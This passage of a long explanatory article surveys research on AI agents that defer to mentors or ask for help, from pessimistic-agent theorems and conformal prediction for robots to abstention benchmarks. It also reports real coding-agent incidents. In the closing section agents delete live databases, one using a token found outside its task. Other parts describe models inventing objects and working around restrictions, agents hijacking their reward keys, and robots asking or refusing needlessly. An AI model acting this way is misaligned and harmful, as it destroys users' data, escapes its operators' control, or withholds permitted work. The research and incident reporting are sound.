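Here w(μ) is the agent's starting weight on the true world, and c_E is the twin's starting weight divided by w(μ), so the denominator is the twin's starting weight. As β approaches 1, the probability does too. If E ever happens, the mentor will almost certainly have chosen the action that caused it.

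The proof depends on the agent never being able to rule out the twin. Until E happens, the twin and the true world make the same predictions, so no observation can favour one over the other. Bad luck can lower the weight of both, but the chance that the true world's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 in 100, and likewise for other fractions. A high enough β therefore keeps the twin among the top models for the agent's whole life. Any policy that would cause E at the next step then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either finds a better policy or defers.

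The designer doesn't have to define E or even think of it. She only needs an upper limit on how much computation it would take to check whether E has happened, so that the agent's models are rich enough to include the twin. This is a large advantage over inverse reward design, in which the robot needed a feature that distinguished lava from other terrain. Delayed harm is harder to cover. Leaving open a gate that a dog will escape through tomorrow is an event that happens today, but checking for it requires predicting the dog's behavior, which may take more computation than the limit allows.

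The other theorem is about reward. If V_t is the true value of following a policy from step t onward, then with probability 1

liminf as t → ∞ of [V_t(pessimistic policy) − V_t(mentor's policy)] ≥ 0

In the limit, the agent's policy is at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent defers goes to 0. Both results assume that the true world and the true mentor are among the agent's models, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

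The agent can do better than its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives 0.5. However high β is, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, which an agent that only imitated the mentor would never learn to do.

But the reward theorem compares the two policies from the agent's situation at step t, a lenient measure that an agent in Hell passes. Only the theorem about unprecedented events rules out that the agent has already ruined its prospects.

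### Why nobody can run the pessimistic agent

The agent would have to weigh an infinite set of world models, each of which can depend on the entire past, and search over all policies under the worst of them. Cohen and Hutter call it an idealized agent and don't claim that its choices can be computed, except with very simple models. Their reward theorem also gives no bound on how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor.

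β may need to be very close to 1. If the twin's starting weight is a millionth of the true world's, the formula guarantees 99% safety only if β is at least 0.99999999, even when w(μ) is 1, its maximum. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first would raise w(μ) but wouldn't change c_E, because the mentor's experience can't distinguish the true world from its twin. More complicated events generally have twins with less weight, so they require an even higher β.

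In a forum post with the same title as his paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen wrote that he didn't know how useful the agent would be once it was pessimistic enough to be safe, and that he thought practical approximations might lose the safety guarantee (michaelcohen, 2020). One approximation he suggested is an adversary that searches for a simple world model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad.

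Cohen also had some reasons for hope. The paper's appendix argues informally that people often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what they have seen, so a 99% pessimistic agent could still outperform them by using those patterns. Moderate pessimism may also be enough to prevent some dangerous behaviour. Suppose an agent can't tell whether its reward depends on its operators' satisfaction or on which keys somebody presses. Seizing the keyboard would earn a high reward under the second hypothesis but a very low one under the first, so an agent that takes both seriously leaves the keyboard alone. Cohen expected pessimism to prevent this kind of behaviour at a much lower β than the theorem's guarantee requires.

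### Asking when the nearest answer is too far away

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) dropped the world models because updating their weights is rarely feasible in a complex environment. Their agent describes each situation as a point in n-dimensional space, with one dimension per measurement. It never observes its reward or risk, and learns only by asking the mentor what to do.

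It relies on an assumption called *local generalization*: an action that the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. For some constant L and any two situations s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance between s and s′

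Suppose L is 0.1, and the mentor has told the mower to mow a lump with a roughness of 1.00. Copying that answer for a lump with a roughness of 1.05 changes the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.005, compared with doing what the mentor would do there.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that an agent that asks its mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. They divide a line of possible situations into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer about one.

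With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of getting through all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

The mentor's behaviour must therefore follow a rule that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension* of a class of rules, which is the largest number of situations for which every possible combination of answers is given by some rule in the class. Rules of the form "mow if the roughness is below some limit" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule spares a smooth lump and mows a rougher one. The proof needs this dimension to be finite and the situations to be reasonably spread out. If an adversary can pick each situation exactly, the proof needs a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure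 that is infinite even for these one-limit rules.

### From a simple learner to a safe one

The 2025 paper extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in a world where the agent's actions affect what it encounters next. *Regret* is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same place and each follows its own actions from there. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the regret is T − 1, so this measure is stricter than the one in Cohen and Hutter's reward theorem.

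At each step, the agent does the following:

1. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the nearest situation in its memory where the mentor chose that same action.
3. If the distance is more than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, does as the mentor does and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. On a small random share of steps it also asks, to train the learning algorithm.

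The agent has to match the action as well as the situation, because the mentor's instruction to avoid a nearby lump gives the mower no reason to mow this one.

Plaut and colleagues prove their result by three *reductions*, each turning a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one. The easiest problem is to predict the mentor's action when the mentor reveals it after every step. Standard algorithms make few mistakes on this problem, roughly the VC dimension times the logarithm of T.

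In the first reduction, the mentor reveals the action on only about k random steps out of T, which multiplies the limit on mistakes by about T/k. The second adds the distance rule, so the agent makes a mistake only when it is close to a situation where the mentor took the same action. By local generalization, each mistake then adds at most Lε to the risk, and the total added risk is at most Lε times the number of mistakes. The third reduction shows that an algorithm with a small total added risk also earns nearly as much as the mentor, because it probably reaches much the same states. Its regret is at most T + 1 times the total added risk.

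With one dimension, a million steps and all constants set to 1, the paper's formulas give k ≈ 31,600 and ε = 0.001. The algorithm makes about 32 mistakes, each adding at most 0.001 to the risk, for a total of about 0.032. Multiplying by a million steps gives a regret of about 32,000 points.

### What the bound means after a million steps

For n dimensions, and ignoring logarithms and constants, both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than

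T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The exponent is below 1, so the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks both go to zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for an agent that faces irreversible errors and infinitely many possible states. Earlier guarantees by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy, both from 2019, covered only a finite number of states, so an agent could eventually ask about every one.

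Dividing by T gives the average. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no agent can lose more than 1 per step.

| Dimensions | Average loss, or share of steps with a question, after a million steps | Steps until it falls to 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.03 | 10^8 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 10^12 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 10^16 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10^44 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 10^404 |

The number of dimensions matters because the agent has to collect answers throughout the space, and the number of small regions in a space grows exponentially with its dimensions. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, although a good description of a scene might need far fewer. Irreversibility doesn't seem to cause this exponential growth. Plaut and colleagues point out that a 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko has exactly the same exponent, even though it assumes that the agent can recover from every error.

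These figures are also lower than the full bound, which includes a logarithmic factor. The logarithm of a million is about 14, and multiplying by it raises the ten-dimensional loss to more than 7 points per step, too high to be useful to a designer. A real agent might do far better than this upper limit, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Designers of household robots that ask for help have turned to statistical guarantees instead.

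An average loss can also be low despite a risk of catastrophe. An average of 0.03 could mean that the agent earns slightly less than the mentor at every step, or that it has a 3% chance of going to Hell near the start and losing everything after that. The bound allows both because it comes from multiplying a total risk by the number of steps. For irreversible harm, the relevant figure is the total risk, which the formula allows to be 53% over the million steps in ten dimensions.

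Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Apart from the problem of dimensions, the standard learner inside it needs a list of rules that approximates every rule the mentor might follow, and producing that list takes a lot of computation. They suggest giving the agent an initial set of recorded examples, so that it doesn't have to ask questions across the whole space.

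### Mentors who are slow, busy or wrong

Both proofs assume that nothing changes while the agent waits for the mentor's answer. A car at 44 mph covers about 20 metres a second, so a remote helper who needs five seconds to look at the picture is too late. In his research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut accepts this objection and proposes that the agent do nothing or follow a fallback policy until help arrives. The agent therefore still needs a safe default, which Uber's car lacked.

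Plaut argues that one person could supervise many agents if they ask for help only when necessary. If answering takes as long as acting, one mentor could serve about 30 agents that each ask on 3% of steps, but only one that asks on 53%. Agents ask most when they are new and little is familiar, so a company that starts many agents at once should expect many questions at the same time.

The mentor must also be competent, because both proofs measure the agent against the mentor. If the mentor is sure to cause a catastrophe eventually, an agent can cause one too and still match the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the use if no such mentor exists.

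"Almost always" is a demanding standard over a long run. Suppose a mentor makes a fatal slip at random in one answer out of 100,000. An agent that asks 31,600 times has a 27% chance of receiving at least one fatal answer. A slip that does no damage at first may do some later, because the agent stores it as a precedent for similar situations.

The mentor's skill at earning reward matters less. Cohen and Hutter's agent can learn to earn more reward than a mediocre mentor, and Kosoy proved that an agent can approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

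Neither proof covers an agent that has reasons to avoid asking the mentor. Plaut agrees that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty. He says he intends his approach to help train an agent to be cooperative, not to detect an uncooperative one.

### When the distance misses the danger

Whether local generalization holds depends on how the situation is described. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption would fail for a description that recorded only size, and a better description would have to place the two spots far apart.

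L measures how bad this can get. If a hedgehog covered in leaves lies only 0.01 from a real heap of leaves on the mower's scale, and mowing over it is certain to be a catastrophe, then L must be at least 100. An L of 100 raises the bound on average loss in one dimension from 0.03 to about 3, which is more than any agent can lose, so the theorem still holds but no longer guarantees the hedgehog's safety.

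The agent doesn't need to know L or have an explicit description of the space, but it must find the exact distance to the nearest stored situation. Plaut and colleagues compare this with having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. Near misses are also a problem for the assumption, because a car that passes a few centimetres from a cyclist is in almost the same situation as one that hits him. Plaut lists the mathematics of such "close calls" as an open problem.

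The experiments in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) suggest how an agent's own sense of similarity can go wrong. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the test it could be anywhere, and the agent jumped over it and carried on to the right. The agent could ask for help from an expert, another agent trained on the test levels.

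The researchers tried five rules under which the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take, and two under which it asked when a standard anomaly detector flagged what it saw. All seven improved on no help. But under the first five rules, the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random times clearly beat those five rules and did about as well as the anomaly detectors.

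To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the test levels, only to learn when asking helps. One received the game screen as input. It asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation of the screen, and it asked *less* often when the coin was present, on 6.1% of steps against 13.4%. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. Going right had always been enough to earn the reward, so the agent's representation apparently didn't include the coin, and no distance measured in that representation could have revealed that the coin had moved.

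In a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, which Plaut summarizes in his agenda, the expert took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. The two best rules were very simple. Under one, the agent asked when its preferred action had a low probability, and under the other, it asked with a fixed probability at each step. More elaborate detectors, including an ensemble like the one that caught the ankle boots, did no better than having the agent ask at the start of randomly chosen levels.

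Plaut warns that the fixed-probability rule works only because running to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. The longer the agent has played without finding the coin, the more likely it is to have asked for help. If the wall killed the player, the agent would often ask too late. He suggests testing that version of the game next.

### When the precedent is a bad guide

Cohen and Hutter's agent also avoids harmless novelties, as did the robot that steered round the pot of gold. In a comment on michaelcohen's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of a big red button, which the agent will probably never press unless it has seen the mentor do so. Shah compares the design with impact penalties. Like critics of those penalties, he doubts that a method with no information about what people value can both rule out every catastrophe and be useful enough to replace other kinds of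 AI. If β is high enough, the agent might always defer to the mentor.

The protection against a given event also ends once the event has happened. If the mentor has mown over one hedgehog and the rewards continued, the twin world in which all reward stops at a hedgehog's death drops to zero weight because its prediction was false. The theorem still applies to the death of a second hedgehog, which is a separate event with its own twin, but that twin is slightly more complicated. It will therefore tend to have less weight, and the protection will tend to require a higher β.

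Precedents can also go out of date. Suppose the mentor approves mowing over heaps of leaves in September, and hedgehogs move into such heaps in November. If the mower's description of a situation leaves out the date, a November heap is at distance zero from a September one, so the mower doesn't ask the mentor. Plaut and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that local generalization holds at every step with the same mentor policy. Cohen and Hutter's agent can model worlds that change with the seasons, but it is impossible to compute.

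### Learning with nobody to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2026) studies an agent that has no mentor. At each step, the agent either follows a policy it learned earlier or abstains, in which case it scores 0 and learns nothing. Following the policy can earn at most 1 point but can lose any amount. The agent knows how far each situation is from its training. It also knows that its policy works at distance zero, and it assumes that the reward changes gradually with distance.

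Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary here, because an agent that always acts on the first step can have an infinite expected loss if situations very far from training are common enough. They also prove that caution isn't enough if every situation is very far from training. The agent then faces the Heaven or Hell problem again. The policy might earn 1 point everywhere or lose heavily everywhere, and the agent can't find out which without acting, so no algorithm can bring its average loss to zero in both cases.

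Between these extremes, their algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar region at a distance of the logarithm of T, about 14 for a million steps. It always abstains outside the boundary. Inside, it divides the space into small cubes and acts in each one until the results show that acting there loses points on average. If situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, the average loss per step goes to zero.

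The boundary limits the loss from any one error, so the agent can make up for it if it runs for long enough. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their model therefore contains no permanently irreparable harm. The agent also has to act in a cube at least once before it can rule that cube out, so a mower using this method would run over some hedgehogs while learning which familiar-looking heaps hide them.

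## Household robots that ask when an instruction or object is unclear

A kitchen robot can't spend millions of steps collecting answers from a mentor, so its designers need a rule for asking that works from the first day. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces such a rule, called KnowNo. The designer chooses how often the robot's plans may be wrong, and the robot asks a person often enough to stay within that limit. Unlike the proofs about mentors, KnowNo needs no measure of how similar two situations are.

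In an example from Ren and colleagues, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The plastic bowl is safe to heat, but the metal one could ruin the microwave or start a fire. Asking which bowl the person meant would prevent that.

### Planning as a multiple-choice question

In KnowNo, a large language model plans the robot's next step. It generates four possible steps from the instruction and a text description of the scene. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and prompts the model for the letter of the correct one. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the probabilities of the five letters can serve as its confidence in the five options.

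The letters matter because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length. When Ren and colleagues used the probabilities of whole sentences instead, the robot needed more help. On instructions with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", it asked for help every time instead of 79% of the time.

The robot still needs a cutoff that separates serious options from unlikely ones. Language models are often confident and wrong, so a designer who simply picked a cutoff would not know how many errors it allows.

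### Computing the cutoff

KnowNo gets its cutoff from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The method needs a calibration set, which is a collection of cases that people have already labelled with the right answer. Each case gets a score:

score = 1 − the model's confidence in the correct option

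If the model gave the correct option a confidence of 0.7, the score is 0.3. A high score means that the model nearly missed the right answer. With N cases and an error target of ε, the cutoff is the score at this position, counting from the smallest:

position = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

With 99 calibration cases and an error target of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.80, the robot keeps every option to which the model gives a confidence of at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. It carries out the option if only one remains and asks a person to choose if there are several.

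The made-up confidences below show what this does with the two bowls.

| Option | Model unsure | Model confident and right | Model confident and wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Metal bowl in the microwave | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Plastic bowl beside the microwave | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Metal bowl beside the microwave | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
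| An option not listed here | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Robot's response | asks which bowl | heats the plastic bowl | heats the metal bowl |

The last column shows the kind of error that the 10% target allows. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are ranked from lowest to highest. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90 places, where its score is no higher than the cutoff and the correct option remains.

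This argument holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. A worse model gets higher scores on the calibration cases, which raises the cutoff, so more options fall below it and the robot asks more often.

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. By the standard formula, if each set has 99 cases, about 1% of sets would leave the robot with the right option 82% of the time or less. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a slightly stricter cutoff, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of calibration sets. For tasks with several steps, they scored each calibration case by the step on which the model had least confidence in the right option.

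### How often the robots succeeded and asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on three real robot systems. One sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, which the instructions only partly revealed, with a target of 75% correct plans. Another fetched, stored and threw away things in an office kitchen, where some instructions were ambiguous or unsafe, with a target of 85%. They tested the third for only ten trials.

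The researchers compared KnowNo with a robot that never asked for help and with Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a chosen level. They tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans to see which method needed less help.

| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
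| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking is clearly helpful, and KnowNo gets the same result as Simple Set with fewer questions. It still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials, even though each trial had only three items. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so this rate probably overstates how often a robot would need to ask in an ordinary kitchen.

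How often the robot asks also depends on the quality of the model. When Ren and colleagues replaced their model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, the rate of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot asked on 86% of kitchen tasks instead of 67%. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the letters D and E, and the method compensated by having the robot ask more questions.

The guarantee covers only the plan. In the kitchen, 87% of plans were correct but the robot completed 76% of tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

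### Where the guarantee is weakest

KnowNo's language model only reads a description of the bowls, and the guarantee assumes that this description is correct. If the camera software reports the metal bowl as plastic, the model may be justifiably confident, and the robot will not ask. In the sorting task, the object detector often confused dark toys such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so Ren and colleagues avoided putting them in the same scene. That was reasonable for a test of planning, but it left out some of the cases in which the robot couldn't tell what an object was. The fifth option doesn't help with misidentified objects because it only covers actions missing from the list.

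The more general weakness is that new cases must resemble the calibration cases. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a formula for how much protection a robot can lose when they don't:

highest possible error rate = ε + N/(N + 1) × (2d − d²)

Here d measures how much the pattern of the robot's errors has changed since calibration, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. With 99 cases and a 10% target, a d of 0.05 raises the limit to about 20%. At a d of 0.70 the limit reaches 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A new kitchen does not raise the limit if the robot's errors there follow the old pattern, but nobody can check that in advance for an object the robot has never encountered.

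*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) applied conformal prediction to five models that predict kidney disease, aiming for answer sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time. Four models met this target on patients from the original dataset. On patients from a different dataset, the models' answer sets contained the right answer only 21 to 25% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin between the two possible answers.

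Ren and colleagues expect a robot to collect its calibration cases in the home where it will work, by asking its user what each instruction meant. This would help with the user's habits and usual belongings, but less with things that visitors bring in later.

Even for familiar cases, the guarantee limits only the average error rate. If 2% of a robot's tasks involve a fire hazard, the robot can get every one of those wrong and still meet a 10% error target. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee didn't hold for individual groups of classes, so the overall guarantee could fail if some classes became more or less common.

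A designer could set a much lower error target, but that takes far more data. For the lawnmower's threshold of one in ten thousand, the formula requires at least 9,999 calibration cases. With fewer, the position it gives is higher than the number of scores, so no cutoff exists and the robot has to ask every time. Labelling 400 single-step cases took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half, so 9,999 would take about 37 hours. A company could do that, but it would still learn little about hazards missing from those cases.

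### Robots that say yes

Without a calibrated cutoff, whether a robot holds back depends on its model's response. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested how often models hold back. They gave six vision-language models, which take both images and text, 1,250 images from robotics datasets and 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Each model described what it would do, but no robot carried out the actions. Refusing and asking for clarification both counted as abstention.

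The instructions fall into eight categories. The rates below are averages over the six models, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Category | Example | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing object | Hand over a rubber duck when there is none | 41% |
| Personal preference | Fetch the user's favorite drink | 25% |
| Contradiction | Hand over a block without touching it | 24% |
| Missing ability | Say whether an orange smells bad | 18% |
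| Too little information | Move "that" over "there" | 12% |
| False premise | Turn off a monitor that is already off | 12% |
| Physically impossible | Put a keyboard in a cup | 9% |
| Ambiguous object | Move the wooden block when there are several | 3% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 26.4%, Llama 4 Maverick on 18.8%, GPT-5.4 on 12.9% and Qwen 3.5 27B on 9.2%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, abstained on 16.5%.

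The two-bowls problem is an ambiguous-object instruction, the category with the lowest abstention rate. GPT-5.4 abstained on none of the 420 instructions in this category. The models abstain far more often when a duck is missing than when several blocks match the instruction, presumably because a missing object leaves them with nothing to pick up, whereas they can pick up any of the matching blocks.

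Yeke and colleagues used another model to sort GPT-5.4's failures by type. In the largest group, with 964 cases, GPT-5.4 picked one of several possible objects and carried on as if the instruction had named it. In 430 cases it invented the object, such as when it made up a red card beside a box and planned to hand the card over. In 134 it invented a state of the scene, such as a door already being open, and continued on that basis. In 137 it found an indirect way around a restriction, such as proposing to push a cup with a cloth when the instruction ruled out touching the cup.

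More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.4 Mini, which abstained on 14.2% of instructions with reasoning switched off and on 9.8% at the highest setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may lead a model to devise a workaround instead of recognizing that it should stop.

Some of these failures matter less than the rates suggest, because the benchmark doesn't weigh the harm of a mistake. Moving the wrong wooden block does almost no harm, and under the first section's rule for asking, a robot should often just pick one. But the models rarely ask when several objects fit the instruction, and a robot with the same habit would be dangerous if one of those objects were a metal bowl.

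The standard prompt also encouraged action. It told each model to respond with "what you would do to complete the task" and did not mention refusing or asking. When Yeke and colleagues added a policy that listed reasons to abstain, with an example for each category, abstention on a sample of 1,000 tasks rose from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

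Every instruction in the test called for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would have scored 100%. The result therefore doesn't establish that the remedy is nearly complete or has almost no drawbacks, though it may look that way.

### Too many questions and too few

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, ran a test that penalizes needless refusals. They used 1,636 questions that a robot could answer from what it had seen and 1,636 that it couldn't, such as whether the floor is wet in a bathroom it hasn't visited. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on 43% of the unanswerable questions, while people abstained on 91%.

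In a part of the test where the robot explored a building, a detailed prompt about abstaining made one system abstain on 99.5% of unanswerable questions, up from 27%. But only half of its abstentions were then justified, the same as if it had always abstained on an even mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) improved scores, but the model did about as well with the images removed, so it had learned which wordings tend to go with unanswerable questions instead of checking the scene. Prompting or fine-tuning can therefore make a robot abstain more often without making it better at judging when it should.

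KnowNo has a related problem. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) separates two errors that an overall help rate doesn't show: asking about a task that was already clear, and acting with confidence on a wrong plan. Its method gives the language model worked examples that explain why certain options were right in similar tasks. The model reasons about the new task, then chooses either with a conformal cutoff or by directly naming the acceptable options. All three versions below used GPT-4, and the two with a cutoff had a target of 85%.

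| Method | Right option kept | Asked | Asked when the task was clear | Wrong when it didn't ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Worked examples with a cutoff | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Worked examples, no cutoff | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

KnowNo met its target almost exactly, yet it asked for help on half the clear tasks and was wrong in a third of the cases where it didn't ask. A confidence cutoff can set the overall error rate, but it can't make a model's confidence higher on clear tasks than on unclear ones. The worked examples made confidence a better guide to which tasks were clear, which reduced both unnecessary questions and mistakes made without asking.

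The version with no guarantee did best on every measure of error in the table. But nothing limits its error rate if the tasks change, although the guarantee would be little help with truly unfamiliar objects either. The data can't show which version is safest, because the three methods confidently chose an unsafe action only about two, three and one times respectively in the 200 test tasks.

The difference is large for the person answering. Wu and colleagues surveyed 50 people and found that 32% of the questions participants wrote for a robot lacked information it would need. Suppose a household gives its robot 40 instructions a day and a third are unclear. At KnowNo's rate, the robot would ask unnecessary questions about 14 of the 27 clear instructions. With worked examples and a cutoff, it would ask roughly two. Someone who gets 14 unnecessary questions a day may well turn the questions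 off.

Requests for help also differ in how much work they require from a person. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) built a robot that asks a conversational question when an instruction is ambiguous, and asks a person to take over the controls only when none of its planned movements would work. To reduce needless questions, the model first lists what the user might have meant and how likely each meaning is. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning instead increased needless questions, raising the rate of questions to nearly 100% in some tests.

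When the robot had to put a cup in one of two bins, people intervened on 6% of steps, counting each question as one step. The rate was 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked whenever an ensemble of policies disagreed. The robot asked more with the ensemble because the policies can disagree about how to grip a cup even when every grip would work. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses this problem by setting the threshold for asking based on whether whole runs of a task succeed, instead of judging each movement separately.

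Like the proofs about mentors, KnowNo's guarantee depends on people answering correctly. In the office kitchen, the robot asked for help on 67% of tasks, so a person who answered one question in twenty wrongly would add up to 3.4 percentage points to the failure rate. Lowering the error target makes the robot ask more often, so the person's mistakes will make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

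## Coding agents and data of unknown ownership

A coding agent is a language model that writes software and runs commands. It can often ask before acting on a folder it doesn't recognize, because the user is often reading its messages and the folder can wait. However, the agent often can't reliably tell whose data it has found. It normally runs under its user's account, so the computer lists the user as the owner of everything in a project, including the agent's own scratch files. A folder called "old" may contain files the agent made an hour ago and no longer needs, or the only copy of somebody's thesis.

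### PocketOS: a deletion meant for the test system

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers relied on. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026), which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day.

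The agent was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. To do this, it used an API token, a kind of password for programs, that it had found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, and he writes that Railway never warned him it could also delete volumes. Railway carried out the command without asking for confirmation. Nine seconds later the database was gone, along with the backups Railway kept on the same volume.

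When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and hadn't checked whether production used the same volume. A language model's explanation of its own earlier action is weak evidence of the cause, but this one is consistent with the command, which contained the volume's ID and nothing that limited it to staging. Looking up which systems used the volume, or asking Crane, would probably have shown whether the deletion would affect production.

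Suppose asking a question would delay the work by five minutes, and recovering from the loss of a production database would take 500 hours. By the first section's rule, the agent should ask whenever the chance of destroying the database is above 1 in 6,000.

Accounts differ on who gave the agent access. The Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the developer gave the model access to production, whereas Crane says the agent went looking for the token. They also differ on how much data survived. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. But *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that PocketOS recovered its data two days later. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* adds that Railway reported the recovery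 and changed its system to delay deletions. If so, the loss of the database was reversible, though the disruption to the rental companies that Saturday could not be undone.

### A live database in the place of a disposable one

In July, Claude Opus 5 emptied the live database of a personal website. The developer described the incident on Reddit, and Antipov (2026) retold the post for the Russian site SecurityLab in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The title quotes the agent's message to the developer: "The database is destroyed. I am to blame."

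The developer had connected the agent directly to the database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a program for managing database structures, to run "migrate diff", which compares two versions of a structure. Prisma first empties a "shadow" database, then builds one of the versions in it. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address for the shadow database.

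Prisma reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It did not recreate two tables because its stored instructions for rebuilding the structure were out of date and didn't include them. Within minutes the agent stopped to check the damage and reported it. The developer could recover most of the data from backups and other copies.

The agent could have caught the mistake by comparing the shadow address with the live one, which was identical, or by counting the rows, since a disposable database shouldn't contain anybody's reviews. But this mistake was easier to make than the one at PocketOS, because the agent had permission to change the database and the command's name suggests that it only compares things. Prisma treated the live database as disposable because the agent had entered its address in the shadow database's slot, much as Uber's software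 treated Elaine Herzberg as stationary because of the label it had given her.

### A home folder and three virtual machines

Users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reported data losses the same month. *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, from it-daily, describes two cases. The investor Matt Shumer said the model had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, and the developer Bruno Lemos said it had deleted his entire production database.

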